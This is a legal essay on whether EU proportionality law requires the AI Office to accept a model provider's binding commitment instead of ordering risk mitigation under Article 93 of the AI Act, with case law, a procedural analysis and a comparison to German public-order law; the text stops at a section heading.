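# Must a regulator prefer commitments to orders when both would reduce a risk equally well?

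## Proportionality, commitments and the argument that joins them

Proportionality is a general principle of European Union law. It requires any measure that a public authority takes against a person or company to be suitable for its aim, no more burdensome than the aim requires, and not excessive in its effects. A commitment is an undertaking that a company offers to settle a regulator's concerns, usually in the hope that the regulator will then not impose measures of its own. In several fields of EU law, a regulator can either accept a commitment or issue an order. Some argue that proportionality limits this choice. In their view, an order is more burdensome than a commitment, so a regulator may not issue an order when a commitment would reduce the risk just as well.

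Suppose the AI Office concludes that one company's model gives too much help to people writing malicious software. The Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include those behind chatbots and agents. Its officials want a filter that blocks such requests, tested by outsiders who try to break it and running within sixty days. Before any order goes out, the company writes to offer the same measures on the same schedule. Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, leaves room for the Commission either to order the measures or to accept the company's commitment to them. The question is whether an order would still be lawful when the public would get the same filter either way.

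### The test

Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union limits EU action, in content and in form, to what the Treaties' objectives require. The mention of form helps the argument for commitments, since an order and a commitment can have identical content. Companies can also rely on Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which recognises the freedom to conduct a business, though only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". Under Article 52(1), a restriction on any Charter right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary for an aim of general interest or for protecting other people's rights. A Commission order to install a filter restricts how a company runs its business, so it must meet those conditions.

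The standard statement of the test comes from a dispute about hormones in livestock. A 1988 directive banned the use of certain hormones in farming, and a group that included Fedesa, a federation of animal-medicine makers, attacked the ban. In the European Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), which lawyers call Fedesa, the judges set out what a ban on an economic activity must satisfy:

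1. The ban must be appropriate, that is, capable of achieving the aim.
2. It must be necessary. Where several appropriate measures are available, "recourse must be had to the least onerous".
3. The disadvantages it causes must not be disproportionate to the aim.

The argument about commitments depends on the necessity test, step 2. Courts often skip step 3, the overall weighing of burdens against benefits. In a case about Scottish alcohol prices, Advocate General Yves Bot, whose role was to give the Court an independent opinion before it ruled, described all three steps, but the Court's reply included only two. In the UK Supreme Court's *Scotch Whisky Association and others v The Lord Advocate and another* (2017), Lord Mance took the omission to be deliberate and read it as a sign of extra respect for the way national authorities choose to protect health. If a company offers a commitment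 that would achieve nearly as much as the order at a tenth of the cost, the necessity test does not help it, because the commitment is not equally effective. The company would have to rely on step 3, which courts use least.

Fedesa also clarifies what "equally effective" means. The challengers proposed a less restrictive alternative to the hormone ban, which was to inform consumers and let them choose. The Court answered that this assumed the ban's only purpose was to reassure consumers. The directive also served public health and removed trade barriers and distortions of competition caused by differing national rules. Informing consumers would not achieve those aims. An alternative has to match the measure on every aim the authority is lawfully pursuing, so a company that addresses only the easiest concern has not offered an equally effective commitment.

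### How closely courts look

The Fedesa judges stated the least-onerous rule but declined to enforce it strictly. Both passages appear in a summary of the case under its English name, *Regina v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food*. Because the Treaty gives lawmakers political responsibilities in agricultural policy and discretion to match, the Court would strike down their measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" for its objective. In Jippes (2001), another farming case, the Court went further, saying that the question was not whether the lawmakers' measure was the only possible one or the best. Taken literally, that leaves little of the least-onerous rule when a court reviews legislation.

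The same light review applies to EU administrators' decisions that involve complex economic or technical assessments. Under this standard, known as manifest error review, a court overturns the assessment only if it is obviously wrong. The Court has never explained how it tells a manifest error from an ordinary one. In some cases a clear and material mistake in the law, the facts or the reasoning seems to have been enough, while in others the judges appear to have required a glaring one. Even when judges defer to the administrator's final judgment, they examine the underlying facts and reasoning in some depth.

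National measures get rougher treatment. *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017) *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017)

 draws the contrast in general terms: acts of the EU usually face a test of manifest disproportion, while acts of the member states usually face a search for the least restrictive means. The Court sees itself as guardian of the single market and suspects national rules of hiding protectionism. In Bordessa (1995) it examined a Spanish law under which anyone taking large sums of cash abroad needed prior authorisation. A prior declaration would have been gentler, because it does not hold up the transaction. Spain objected that only an authorisation system let it punish offenders under criminal law. The Court found no sufficient proof that Spain could not attach criminal penalties to a failure to declare, and the authorisation requirement fell.

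A Commission order to a single company doesn't fit neatly into either pattern. The order is an act of an EU institution and may rest on a difficult technical assessment, which favours light review. But it is not a legislature's political choice, and it restricts one identifiable company's Charter rights, so there are also grounds for stricter review. The ruling closest to the question, Alrosa, concerns commitments in competition law.

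### Who has to prove that the gentler measure would work

Italy's Highway Code allowed cars, but not motorcycles, to tow trailers. The Commission sued, arguing that the ban kept out other countries' trailers because nobody in Italy would buy a motorcycle trailer they could not use. Italy defended the ban on road safety grounds. In *Commission v Italy* (2009), the European Court of Justice required Italy to show that its rule was appropriate and necessary, but held that a state need not prove that "no other conceivable measure" could achieve the aim under the same conditions. The judges accepted that other measures might secure some level of safety for motorcycles with trailers, but they upheld the ban, partly because a state may prefer general and simple rules that drivers understand and officials can easily supervise.

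Both parts of that ruling bear on commitments. A regulator might use the point about simplicity to argue that it cannot supervise a dozen tailored promises from a dozen companies. This argument has some force when the alternative is a uniform rule, but much less when the alternative is an order addressed to one company, since that order is already tailored. The limit on the burden of proof also helps the regulator less than it first appears. The Court was protecting authorities from having to imagine and refute every possible alternative. A written offer with a date and named testers is a concrete alternative, so a regulator that ignores it can hardly plead that it was hypothetical.

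The Scottish case shows how much then depends on how the aim is described. Scotland had legislated for a minimum alcohol price of 50 pence per unit, and drinks producers argued that a higher excise tax would achieve the same aim with less harm to trade. The European Court of Justice (2015) repeated that a restriction on trade is not justified if less restrictive measures can protect health as effectively. It thought a tax was probably less restrictive because it leaves sellers free to set their prices. Scotland objected that a tax would also affect moderate drinkers. The Court rejected this objection because Scotland had said it wanted to reduce drinking across the population as well as among heavy drinkers, so the additional benefits of a tax were, if anything, a reason to prefer it. But the Court left the final comparison to the judges in Scotland.

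The headline of the European Court of Justice's press release, *La loi écossaise introduisant un prix minimum de vente par unité d'alcool* (2015), describes the Scottish law as contrary to EU law where less restrictive tax measures are possible. Two years later, the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld minimum pricing, as the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2017) reported. According to a case summary, *Scotch Whisky Association and Others v The Lord Advocate and Another*, the British judges found that the law had been intended from the outset partly to address extremely heavy drinking in deprived communities. A tax would not serve that specific aim as well as a minimum price, because it would raise the price of expensive drinks as well as cheap ones and so fall more heavily on moderate drinkers. Dunne, in *Minimum Alcohol Pricing*, contrasts the two courts' approaches and takes the difference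 as evidence of how elusive proportionality is. A company's commitment is hard to assess for the same reason, since the number of adequate alternatives depends on how specifically the aim is defined. Many filters would achieve "less help for hackers", but perhaps only one would achieve "no working exploit code for anonymous users by March".

### The level of protection and uncertain risks

The authority may choose, within the limits of the law, how much safety it wants. In the trailer case, the European Court of Justice allowed each member state to set its own degree of road safety, and added that a stricter rule is not disproportionate merely because a neighbouring state has a laxer one. For commitments, "equally effective" therefore means reaching the level of protection the authority has lawfully chosen, as reliably and quickly as an order would, even if a less strict regulator would accept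 less.

An authority that picks the level of protection can abuse that power, because it can always define the level so that only its own order will reach it. The necessity test would then rule nothing out. The case law partly prevents this. Once an authority has chosen its level, it must act proportionately within that choice. The European Court of Justice also required in the Scottish case that a restrictive measure pursue its aim consistently and systematically. A regulator that accepted outside testing from one company but called the same testing inadequate when a rival offered it would have to explain the difference.

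Many of the risks in question are uncertain. The precautionary principle allows an authority to act before science has established that a risk is real or how serious it is, as long as the authority starts from the best available evidence and not from pure hypothesis. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), reads the AI Act as combining precaution with proportionality, with bans on uses that pose intolerable risks and graded duties below them that reduce risk to an acceptable level without guaranteeing its removal. Teichmann's tiers concern AI systems sorted by use rather than general-purpose models, but the relevant part here is the combination of precaution and proportionality.

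Under the precautionary principle, a regulator does not first have to prove that a model is dangerous, as a company might demand. The principle is less help in choosing between an order and a commitment. If both require the same filter, any doubt about whether it will stop hackers applies equally to both. The remaining doubt is whether the company will do what it offered, on time, and keep doing it. Precaution gives the regulator good reason to insist on reporting duties and penalties, but if the company agrees to both, it is harder to see why the principle would still support an order.

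### A promise, a binding commitment and an order

Much of the dispute depends on which instrument the company means. A voluntary promise is a public pledge or company policy that no regulator has made binding. A binding commitment is an offer from the company that the regulator makes legally enforceable by a decision. An order is a measure the regulator imposes.

| | Who writes the content | What happens on breach | Does the regulator find an infringement? |
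|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | The company | No penalty for breaking the promise itself; bad publicity, or a new investigation | No |
| Binding commitment | The company, often after bargaining with the regulator | Fines or a reopened case, depending on the statute | Usually not |
| Order | The regulator | Fines, depending on the statute | Often, though some statutes allow orders on the basis of risk alone |

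In the trailer case, after the Commission's first formal letter, Italy voluntarily promised in June 2003 to change its rules and remove the obstacle. The Commission heard nothing more, sent a further warning in December, got no reply, and went to court. Italy defended the ban there, despite having promised to repeal it, and won. The broken promise did not count against it in the judgment. A regulator who prefers an enforceable measure to a voluntary promise can point to episodes like this one, and proportionality does not require it to treat the two as equally reliable.

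### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. An order is lawful only if it is necessary.
2. A commitment burdens the company less than an order does.
3. This commitment would work equally well.
4. So the order is unlawful.

The necessity requirement is sound law, but how much of it a court will enforce varies. The rule laid down in Fedesa binds the regulator in full, while the court may check only for manifest error, so a regulator can breach the rule and still survive review. If the legislation itself requires an order whenever certain facts are present, the regulator has no choice to which proportionality could apply. The company then has to challenge the legislation, which courts review most lightly.

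A voluntary promise is clearly a lighter burden than an order, but it is much harder to show that a binding commitment is. In the filter example, if an order and a binding commitment both require the filter within sixty days, with the same fine for failure, the engineers do the same work and the company runs the same financial risk. If the two burdens are equal, neither is the least onerous, and the necessity test leaves the regulator free to choose. A commitment may even be heavier, since a company eager to close a case can promise more than the regulator had power to demand. The company's consent does not obviously reduce the burden either, when an order is already on the way.

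A commitment may still have two advantages for the company. It usually avoids a finding of infringement, which can damage the company's reputation and help others sue it. It also lets the company write the terms, which saves money if the company knows a cheaper way to reach the same result. The second advantage seems stronger, because a cheaper filter can stop just as many attacks, whereas omitting the finding loses something useful to the public. A finding tells other companies what the law requires and gives injured people something to rely on. If the regulator is lawfully pursuing those aims too, a commitment without the finding fails for the same reason that consumer information failed in Fedesa.

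Whether a commitment would work as well as an order is mostly a question of evidence. The regulator will ask whether the company can deliver on time, whether anyone can verify that it has, and what happens if it stops complying. Bordessa suggests that judges, at least when they review closely, will not take an authority's word that the less restrictive measure can't be enforced effectively. A regulator that can make a commitment binding and fine the company for breaching it would struggle to reject the offer on the ground that promises are unenforceable. It could still reject an offer that was vague, or one from a company that had broken its last commitment.

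These two premises are in tension, which is probably the main weakness of the argument. A commitment without penalties and reporting duties is less burdensome than an order but also less reliable, and adding them to make it equally reliable makes it nearly as burdensome. The argument needs an offer that keeps everything that makes an order effective and drops a burden that contributes nothing. Such offers surely exist, but they are rarer than the general statement of the argument implies.

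Even if the premises hold, the conclusion may fail because the company made its offer too late. In Jippes the Court said that it would judge lawmakers' predictions on the information available when they adopted the measure. On that approach, an offer made after an order cannot show that the order was unlawful from the start. The Scottish judges had to consider evidence available when they ruled, but minimum pricing had not yet come into force.

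### A duty to accept and a duty to consider

The argument could support either of two duties. The stronger is a duty to accept, under which an order is unlawful if an equally effective commitment was on offer. This duty follows only if every premise is true. The weaker is a duty to consider, under which the regulator must examine a commitment that a company offers and give reasons for refusing it, but may still issue the order. This duty requires only a serious offer that might be less burdensome than an order and might work.

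The weak form has firmer support in the general case law. *ECJ Trade and Environment* (2006) describes a case in which Austria had banned certain traffic to cut pollution and move freight onto the railways. The Court accepted the environmental aim but ruled against the ban because Austria had not first carefully examined less restrictive measures. A state considering such a radical measure could reject the alternatives only if they were clearly shown to be inadequate. The case concerned a national restriction on trade, which courts review closely, and the alternatives were measures Austria itself could have taken, not offers from hauliers. Still, a duty to examine alternatives before imposing a ban extends fairly naturally to commitments. Article 41 of the Charter adds a general obligation on the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions.

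Under manifest error review, a duty to accept an equally effective offer is also harder to enforce than a duty to consider it. To enforce the duty to accept, a judge must find that the company's filter was just as good, which is unlikely if the judge defers to the Commission on whether a filter will work. The same judge can readily see that the decision never mentions the company's offer, or rejects it because of a factual mistake. But the company gains more by winning on the duty to accept. If a court annuls an order on that ground, the regulator cannot lawfully issue it again while the offer stands and the facts stay the same. If the court annuls it because the regulator failed to consider the offer, officials can read the offer properly, write down why it falls short, and issue the same order again.

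## How the AI Act lets the Commission order mitigation or accept commitments

The AI Act does not spell out either duty for general-purpose models. Its main provision on the subject is Article 93, three short paragraphs near the end of a procedure that begins with questions and can end with a fine. The procedure applies to providers, the companies that develop a model, or have it developed, and place it on the EU market. The Act provides for commitments only for models with systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

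Providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026, according to an overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Article 88*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the Commission exclusive power over these duties, though national authorities can ask it to act. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports that the AI Office expected its informal talks with companies to continue after August and perhaps intensify, and that it might use its formal powers where talks did not resolve its concerns.

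### From the first question to a fine

In the malicious-software example, the AI Office would probably begin by asking for documents. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission request the documentation a provider must draw up and anything else it needs to check compliance. In the request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.

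The next step is to test the model. Under *Article 92*, in the same European Commission edition, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also evaluate a model, without requesting documents first, to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, allows evaluators to ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what they test.

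If the evaluation confirms that the model gives hackers too much help, the Commission can turn to *Article 93*, again in the European Commission's edition. Paragraph 1 lets it request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- (a) measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) measures to mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
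- (c) restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Under Article 93(2), the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests measures. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during that dialogue to mitigate such a risk, the Commission may, under paragraph 3, make the offer binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". The Office may also hold a structured dialogue before it requests information or access to the model, but the Commission's power to make commitments binding applies only to the dialogue under Article 93.

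A request under Article 93(1) is in substance an order. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, makes intentional or negligent failure to comply with a requested measure a ground for a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Recital 164, a non-binding explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, describes these requests as a way of enforcing the provider's obligations, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

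The Commission opens formal proceedings only when it is considering a fine. Article 5(2) of the procedural regulation confirms that it may use its other powers before opening them. The Commission can therefore order a provider to install a filter, or settle the matter by accepting a binding commitment, without opening formal proceedings.

Article 5(3) goes further by letting the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, in urgent cases that risk serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, one that looks sound on first examination, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market. The legal basis for this power looks less secure than the rest. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for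 evaluations and for fining proceedings. Neither provision mentions interim measures, nor do Articles 91 to 93. A provider would probably argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the lawmakers never granted. The Commission could answer that Article 93(1)(c) already lets it restrict a model and that an interim measure is a faster way of doing so.

If the power survives, both sides can use it in arguing about commitments. The Commission can say that an emergency calls for an immediate order. A provider can say that once an interim measure has contained the danger, the Commission has time to examine an offer properly, so it can't refuse the offer merely because negotiations are slow.

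### What the Commission must establish before it orders mitigation

Point (b) sets the highest bar in Article 93. The concern must come from an evaluation by the AI Office. A newspaper story about hackers, or even a worrying answer to an information request, isn't enough on its own. But the concern need not amount to proof, and the Commission doesn't have to find that the provider broke any rule.

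Because a provider has no finding of infringement to avoid here, it gains less from a binding commitment than it would elsewhere. It still gets to write the terms and receives a declaration that there are no further grounds for action.

Commitments can also come earlier than orders. Paragraph 3 requires only an offer made in the dialogue, not a completed evaluation or a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission might therefore secure the filter by commitment in March even if it could not lawfully order one until an evaluation ended in June. The provider hardly needs the proportionality argument until the evaluation is finished and both instruments are available, because before then the Commission has no power under point (b) to order the filter.

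Point (a) is odder because it covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. Article 53 contains the documentation and copyright duties of all model providers, and Article 54 makes providers from outside the EU appoint a representative. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks. As written, point (a) doesn't let the Commission demand compliance with Article 55. To make a provider mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission has to use point (b), which requires an evaluation.

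The omission may be deliberate, since systemic risks are harder to judge than missing paperwork, but the drafting history suggests another explanation. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note to member states' representatives shortly before the final negotiations, contains an early draft that put the ordinary duties and the systemic-risk duties in separate chapters. In that draft, point (a) referred in square brackets to the chapter on obligations for providers of general-purpose models. A version from February 2024, *Article 68k*, still referred to a chapter by number. When the drafters replaced the chapter reference with article numbers, they may have listed only the articles from the ordinary chapter. Either way, the omission does not protect a provider from fines, because Article 101 covers infringements of the Act's "relevant provisions" generally,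 and for a provider of a model with systemic risk those must include Article 55.

The 2023 draft also explains a gap in point (c). The draft treated restriction, withdrawal and recall as forms of mitigation, so all of them required an evaluation that had raised serious concern. The final text moved them to point (c) without repeating that condition. Read literally, Article 93 requires more evidence for ordering a filter than for taking the whole model off the market. Proportionality would probably prevent that result, because a court could hardly find a recall "necessary" on weaker evidence than the Act requires for a filter.

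### Does Article 93 contain a duty to accept?

The best textual argument for a duty to accept starts with the phrase "where necessary and appropriate". In Fedesa, the Court used the same two words for the first two steps of proportionality. If Article 93 uses them in that sense, necessity is an express condition of the power to issue the order, not just a general principle. The order for the filter then fails that condition when a binding commitment to the same filter is available.

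The order of the paragraphs supports this reading. The dialogue comes "before a measure is requested", which suggests that the lawmakers wanted the two sides to look for a solution first. And if the Commission can declare that no grounds for action remain once it has accepted a good enough commitment, the provider can ask what grounds it had for refusing one. The word "may" in paragraph 3 does not rule out this reading, because in EU legislation "may" often just gives an authority a power, which it must still use proportionately.

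The text better supports the case against a duty to prefer commitments. Paragraph 3 applies only to offers made during a structured dialogue, and paragraph 2 lets the AI Office decide whether to hold one. Strictly read, paragraph 3 therefore doesn't cover an uninvited offer, even a perfect one, until the Office opens a dialogue. Lawmakers who wanted to give companies a right to settle would be unlikely to let the regulator decide whether settlement talks take place.

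Article 92 puts the gentler measure first by allowing an evaluation to check compliance only where the information already gathered is "insufficient". The lawmakers could have written a similar rule into Article 93, allowing an order only where the commitments on offer were insufficient, but they did not.

"Necessary" can also be read more narrowly, to mean only that the model needs a filter, whether by order or by commitment. On that reading, a provider that offers the filter concedes that the model needs one, which is what makes the order necessary. The provider would reply that an order achieves nothing if it requires what the provider is already bound to do. That is a good reply once the Commission has made the commitment binding, but until then the provider has no obligation to add the filter.

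A weaker argument against the duty relies on a difference in wording, but proportionality comes from the Treaty and the Charter, so the AI Act's wording cannot exempt the Commission from it. Article 91(3) allows certain information requests where access is "necessary and proportionate", while Article 93 has "necessary and appropriate", which may mean that lawmakers wanted a looser test for orders. The difference was already in the 2023 draft, but that draft's version of Article 93 had the Commission "request providers to [...] require a provider to implement mitigation measures", and in a text drafted so carelessly, small differences in wording are weak evidence of intent.

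The declaration that there are no further grounds for action also gives the Commission a reason to hesitate before accepting a commitment. Suppose it wants the filter now and also wants to fine the provider for neglecting the risk all year. It can still pursue the fine after ordering the filter, but if it accepts a commitment instead, the provider will argue that the declaration closed the whole matter. The Commission might avoid this by limiting the declaration to the need for further mitigation, which Article 93 doesn't clearly allow or forbid. If it can't limit the declaration, a commitment may serve one of its lawful aims less well than an order would, even if the filter is identical.

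It is hard to find a commentator, in English or German, who says whether Article 93 obliges the Commission to accept an adequate offer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* comes closest to the subject. It describes the AI Office as able to "require" measures and finds that Article 93(3) closely resembles the commitments procedure in EU competition law. The comparison matters because EU courts have already ruled on competition commitments, but it doesn't settle how far those rulings apply to a safety law.

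On the Act's wording alone, a duty to accept commitments looks possible but unlikely. A court could find one in the word "necessary", but it would have to treat a dialogue that the Act makes optional as almost compulsory.

### The newer clause for AI systems

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a second, fuller commitments clause to the AI Act. The new clause, Article 75b, covers certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or corporate group that developed the model, and AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. A chatbot and its underlying model can therefore fall under different clauses, even when one company makes both and the AI Office supervises both. Article 75b closely follows a clause in the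 Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

| | Models with systemic risk (Article 93(3)) | AI systems under the AI Office (Articles 75b to 75d) |
|---|---|---|
| When can the company make an offer? | During a structured dialogue, if the AI Office opens one | At any time during the AI Office's investigation proceedings |
| Can the regulator accept it? | "May" | "May" |
| Must it give reasons for rejecting an inadequate offer? | No express rule | Yes, in a reasoned decision when it concludes the proceedings |
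| When can it reopen the case? | No rule in the article; the procedural regulation covers fining proceedings | Material change in the facts, breach of the commitment, or incomplete, incorrect or misleading information |
| Can it fine a breach of the commitment? | No express ground | Yes |
| Can it impose daily penalties until the company complies? | No express power | Yes, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
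| Must it publish the decision? | No express rule | Yes |

Even Article 75b does not clearly impose a duty to accept commitments. The AI Office must reject an offer, with reasons, if it considers the offer unable to ensure effective compliance, but the clause does not cover an adequate offer that the Office would rather not take. A company could argue that the Office must accept any adequate offer, because inadequacy is the only ground for rejection in the text. The Office would reply that the word "may" gives it a choice. The clause does clearly require officials to form a view on whether the offer would work and to write that view down, which comes close to an express duty to consider the offer.

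The Omnibus did not amend Article 93. Its amendments to the enforcement chapter skip from Article 77 to Article 95, and the Commission's edition, which follows the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026, marks no change to the article. So the lawmakers included a requirement to give reasons for one set of commitments and, in the same month, left it out for the other. The obvious inference is that the Commission does not have to give model providers reasons when it rejects their offers.

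That inference is weak. The Parliament and Council described their changes as targeted. According to their preamble, the AI Office's powers over AI systems, which it borrows from national market regulators, needed specifying and limiting. The legislators were setting out these new powers and had no particular reason to reconsider Article 93. More importantly, the Charter's general duty to give reasons applies even if a particular article doesn't repeat it. Wording like that in Article 75b makes the duty to consider easier to prove, but a model provider has other grounds for claiming that duty exists.

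The missing rule on fines matters because a regulator can't fine a company under a general principle, even though such a principle can require the regulator to give reasons.

### What happens if the company breaks its commitment

Article 101 lists four grounds for fining a model provider: infringing the relevant provisions of the Act, failing to answer information requests properly, failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. It doesn't list breaking a binding commitment as a ground for a fine.

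The Commission could argue in two ways that its power to fine covers breach of a binding commitment. First, it might say that a commitment becomes a "measure requested under Article 93" once the Commission has made it binding. The procedural regulation offers some support, since it mentions measures that the Commission has requested "pursuant to Article 93(3)", the paragraph on commitments. But this looks like a slip for Article 93(1), and the same sentence lists binding commitments separately. The Commission also cannot enlarge its power to fine through its own implementing rules. Second, it might argue that a provider that defies a binding decision infringes Article 93 itself, but courts tend to read penalty clauses narrowly. Article 75c weakens both arguments, because there the lawmakers listed breach of a commitment as its own ground, next to infringements of the Act and failure to comply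 with other decisions.

So if the provider switches the filter off after two months, the Commission probably can't fine it for that alone. The Commission can show that switching off the filter also infringed Article 55, which means proving that the provider failed to mitigate a systemic risk adequately. Or it can order the filter under Article 93(1)(b) and impose a fine if the provider ignores the order. If the Commission had ordered the filter in the first place, it could have imposed a fine without taking either of these steps.

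A provider that would face a €600 million fine for defying an order has a stronger reason to obey than one that would face only a new investigation for breaking a commitment, so the commitment is less reliable than the order. This weakens the argument for a duty to accept commitments more than anything in the wording of Article 93 does. The provider cannot solve the problem by volunteering to pay fines, because its consent does not give the Commission a power that the Act does not grant. It could offer terms that enforce themselves, such as automatically shutting off the model's coding features in the EU whenever outside testers get past the filter. That might make a commitment nearly as reliable as an order, at least for a provider with a good record.

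Under Article 6(2) of the procedural regulation, the Commission can reopen fining proceedings it has closed, including when the provider has not respected its binding commitments, when the measures have proved ineffective, or when the systemic risk has changed significantly. But if the Commission accepted the commitment before opening any proceedings, it has none to reopen and would have to start them. The provider would presumably object that the earlier decision had declared the matter finished, and Article 93 doesn't specify when that declaration stops applying.

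The regulation protects the Commission against a provider that prolongs negotiations until the time to impose a fine runs out. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The Commission can therefore discuss commitments with little risk of losing its power to fine, though the model may stay dangerous during the talks.

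When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must also take account of commitments made under Article 93(3) and in codes of practice. (The official English text omits the verb "take" and reads "shall also into account commitments".) The Act does not say whether commitments raise or lower the fine. Presumably a provider that kept its commitment should pay less, while one that broke it can expect no discount and perhaps a larger fine. The article on fines also mentions how to fix a "periodic penalty payment", a daily penalty, but contains no power to impose one. The Omnibus created that power for AI systems but not for models.

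### The right to be heard and the way to court

Article 94 is the firmest basis for a duty to consider commitments. Its single sentence, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of a 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the system by which authorities check products on sale. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The authority must also give the company at least ten working days to be heard before it acts, unless the matter is too urgent. In that case, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

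A provider facing an order for the filter can use the hearing to submit its own offer in writing. The Commission may still decline to open a structured dialogue, but it must give exact grounds for the order. If it does not explain in those grounds why the offer is inadequate, the provider can reasonably argue that the Commission did not properly hear it.

Providers have more procedural rights when the Commission plans a fine than when it plans only an order. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond, under Article 101. The procedural regulation gives the provider at least 21 days and up to 50 pages for its response, and lets it see the Commission's file after receiving the findings. A provider facing only an order under Article 93 has no right under that regulation to see the file, so it may have to argue that its filter works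 as well as the Commission's without having read the tests that persuaded the Commission to act.

The provider can almost certainly challenge the order in court, even though the Act calls it a request. In IBM (1981), the European Court of Justice looked past the form of a measure and asked whether it had binding legal effects that changed the company's position. An instruction that a company can ignore only at the risk of a fine has such effects. According to Recital 169 (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*), the Court of Justice can also review all Commission decisions under the Act.

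The Commission could respond that an Article 93 request is only a preliminary step and that the provider should wait and challenge the fine. Under Article 93, the Commission makes commitments binding "by decision", but the article doesn't use that phrase for requests. For AI systems, the Omnibus also distinguishes a simple request for information, which a company need not answer, from a request by decision, which it must. But Article 101 attaches the fine to the request itself, so a provider that waited would have to break the order before it could go to court.

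Waiting is also risky because a company has two months to ask the EU courts to annul a measure, and the courts generally don't let it challenge a decision later if it could have done so in time. A provider that wants to argue that its commitment made the order unnecessary should therefore sue when the order arrives. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, so the provider may have to build the Commission's version of the filter while still defending its own in court.

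The courts also have more power over fines than over orders. When they review an order, they decide whether it was lawful, and on technical questions they are likely to look only for manifest errors. Article 101 gives them unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on their own judgment. A provider that made a serious offer but lost its challenge to the order might still persuade the judges to count the offer in its favour when they set the fine.

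### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, also contains "commitments", which can cause confusion. Companies choose whether to sign the Code. Its chapter on safety and security sets out how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties under Article 55, and a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised technical standard. A provider that does not follow the Code must show that it complies by other adequate means.

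A company that signs the Code makes a voluntary promise, not a commitment under Article 93(3). The promise is not part of a particular investigation, and no Commission decision makes it binding on the company. It still has some legal consequences. The AI Office can monitor whether the company keeps it, the Commission must take it into account when setting a fine, and a company that departs from the Code loses its easiest way of showing that it complies with Article 55.

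The lawmakers considered giving the Code more force. Under the 2023 draft, a provider that adhered to a code approved by the Commission would have been presumed to comply with the law. The final Act kept that presumption for harmonised standards but dropped it for codes, though it still let the Commission approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Omnibus then removed this power, and the Commission now only assesses codes and publishes its view of their adequacy. Article 89 still has the AI Office monitoring adherence to "approved" codes, wording left over from the old scheme.

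Because the Code is vague about priorities, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) already draws on proportionality to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It also draws on effet utile, the principle that one should read EU rules so that they work in practice. The two principles can conflict, and they would also do so in a dispute about an order. A provider would cite proportionality to have its commitment accepted, while the Commission would cite effet utile to insist on an order, which it can enforce with a fine.

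The Code could still help a provider show that its offer is good enough. If the Commission has publicly judged the Code adequate for Article 55, and a provider offers to bring its model up to the Code's standard under outside supervision, the Commission would have to explain why that falls short to reject that offer. It may well be able to, because the Code is general and an evaluation under Article 92 may have found a specific weakness that calls for more. And if the provider had already signed the Code and its model was helping hackers anyway, an offer to follow the Code would add very little.

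## German public-order law: a right to offer an equally effective means

German legislators put something close to the duty to accept into public-order law decades before the AI Act. Local authorities and the police use this branch of state law to deal with dangers such as a crumbling wall. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the rule is section 21 of the public-order act, the *Gesetz über Aufbau und Befugnisse der Ordnungsbehörden* (1980). If several means could avert a danger, the authority need name only one of them. But if the person under the order asks to use an equally effective alternative, the authority must allow it, provided the public is no worse affected. German lawyers call the alternative an *Austauschmittel*, a substitute means.

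Berlin has the same rule, as does Bavaria in Article 5 of its police act (*Ermessen, Wahl der Mittel*). In all three states the authority "must" allow the substitute once the conditions are met, whereas under Article 93 of the AI Act the Commission "may" accept a commitment.

### The chestnut tree

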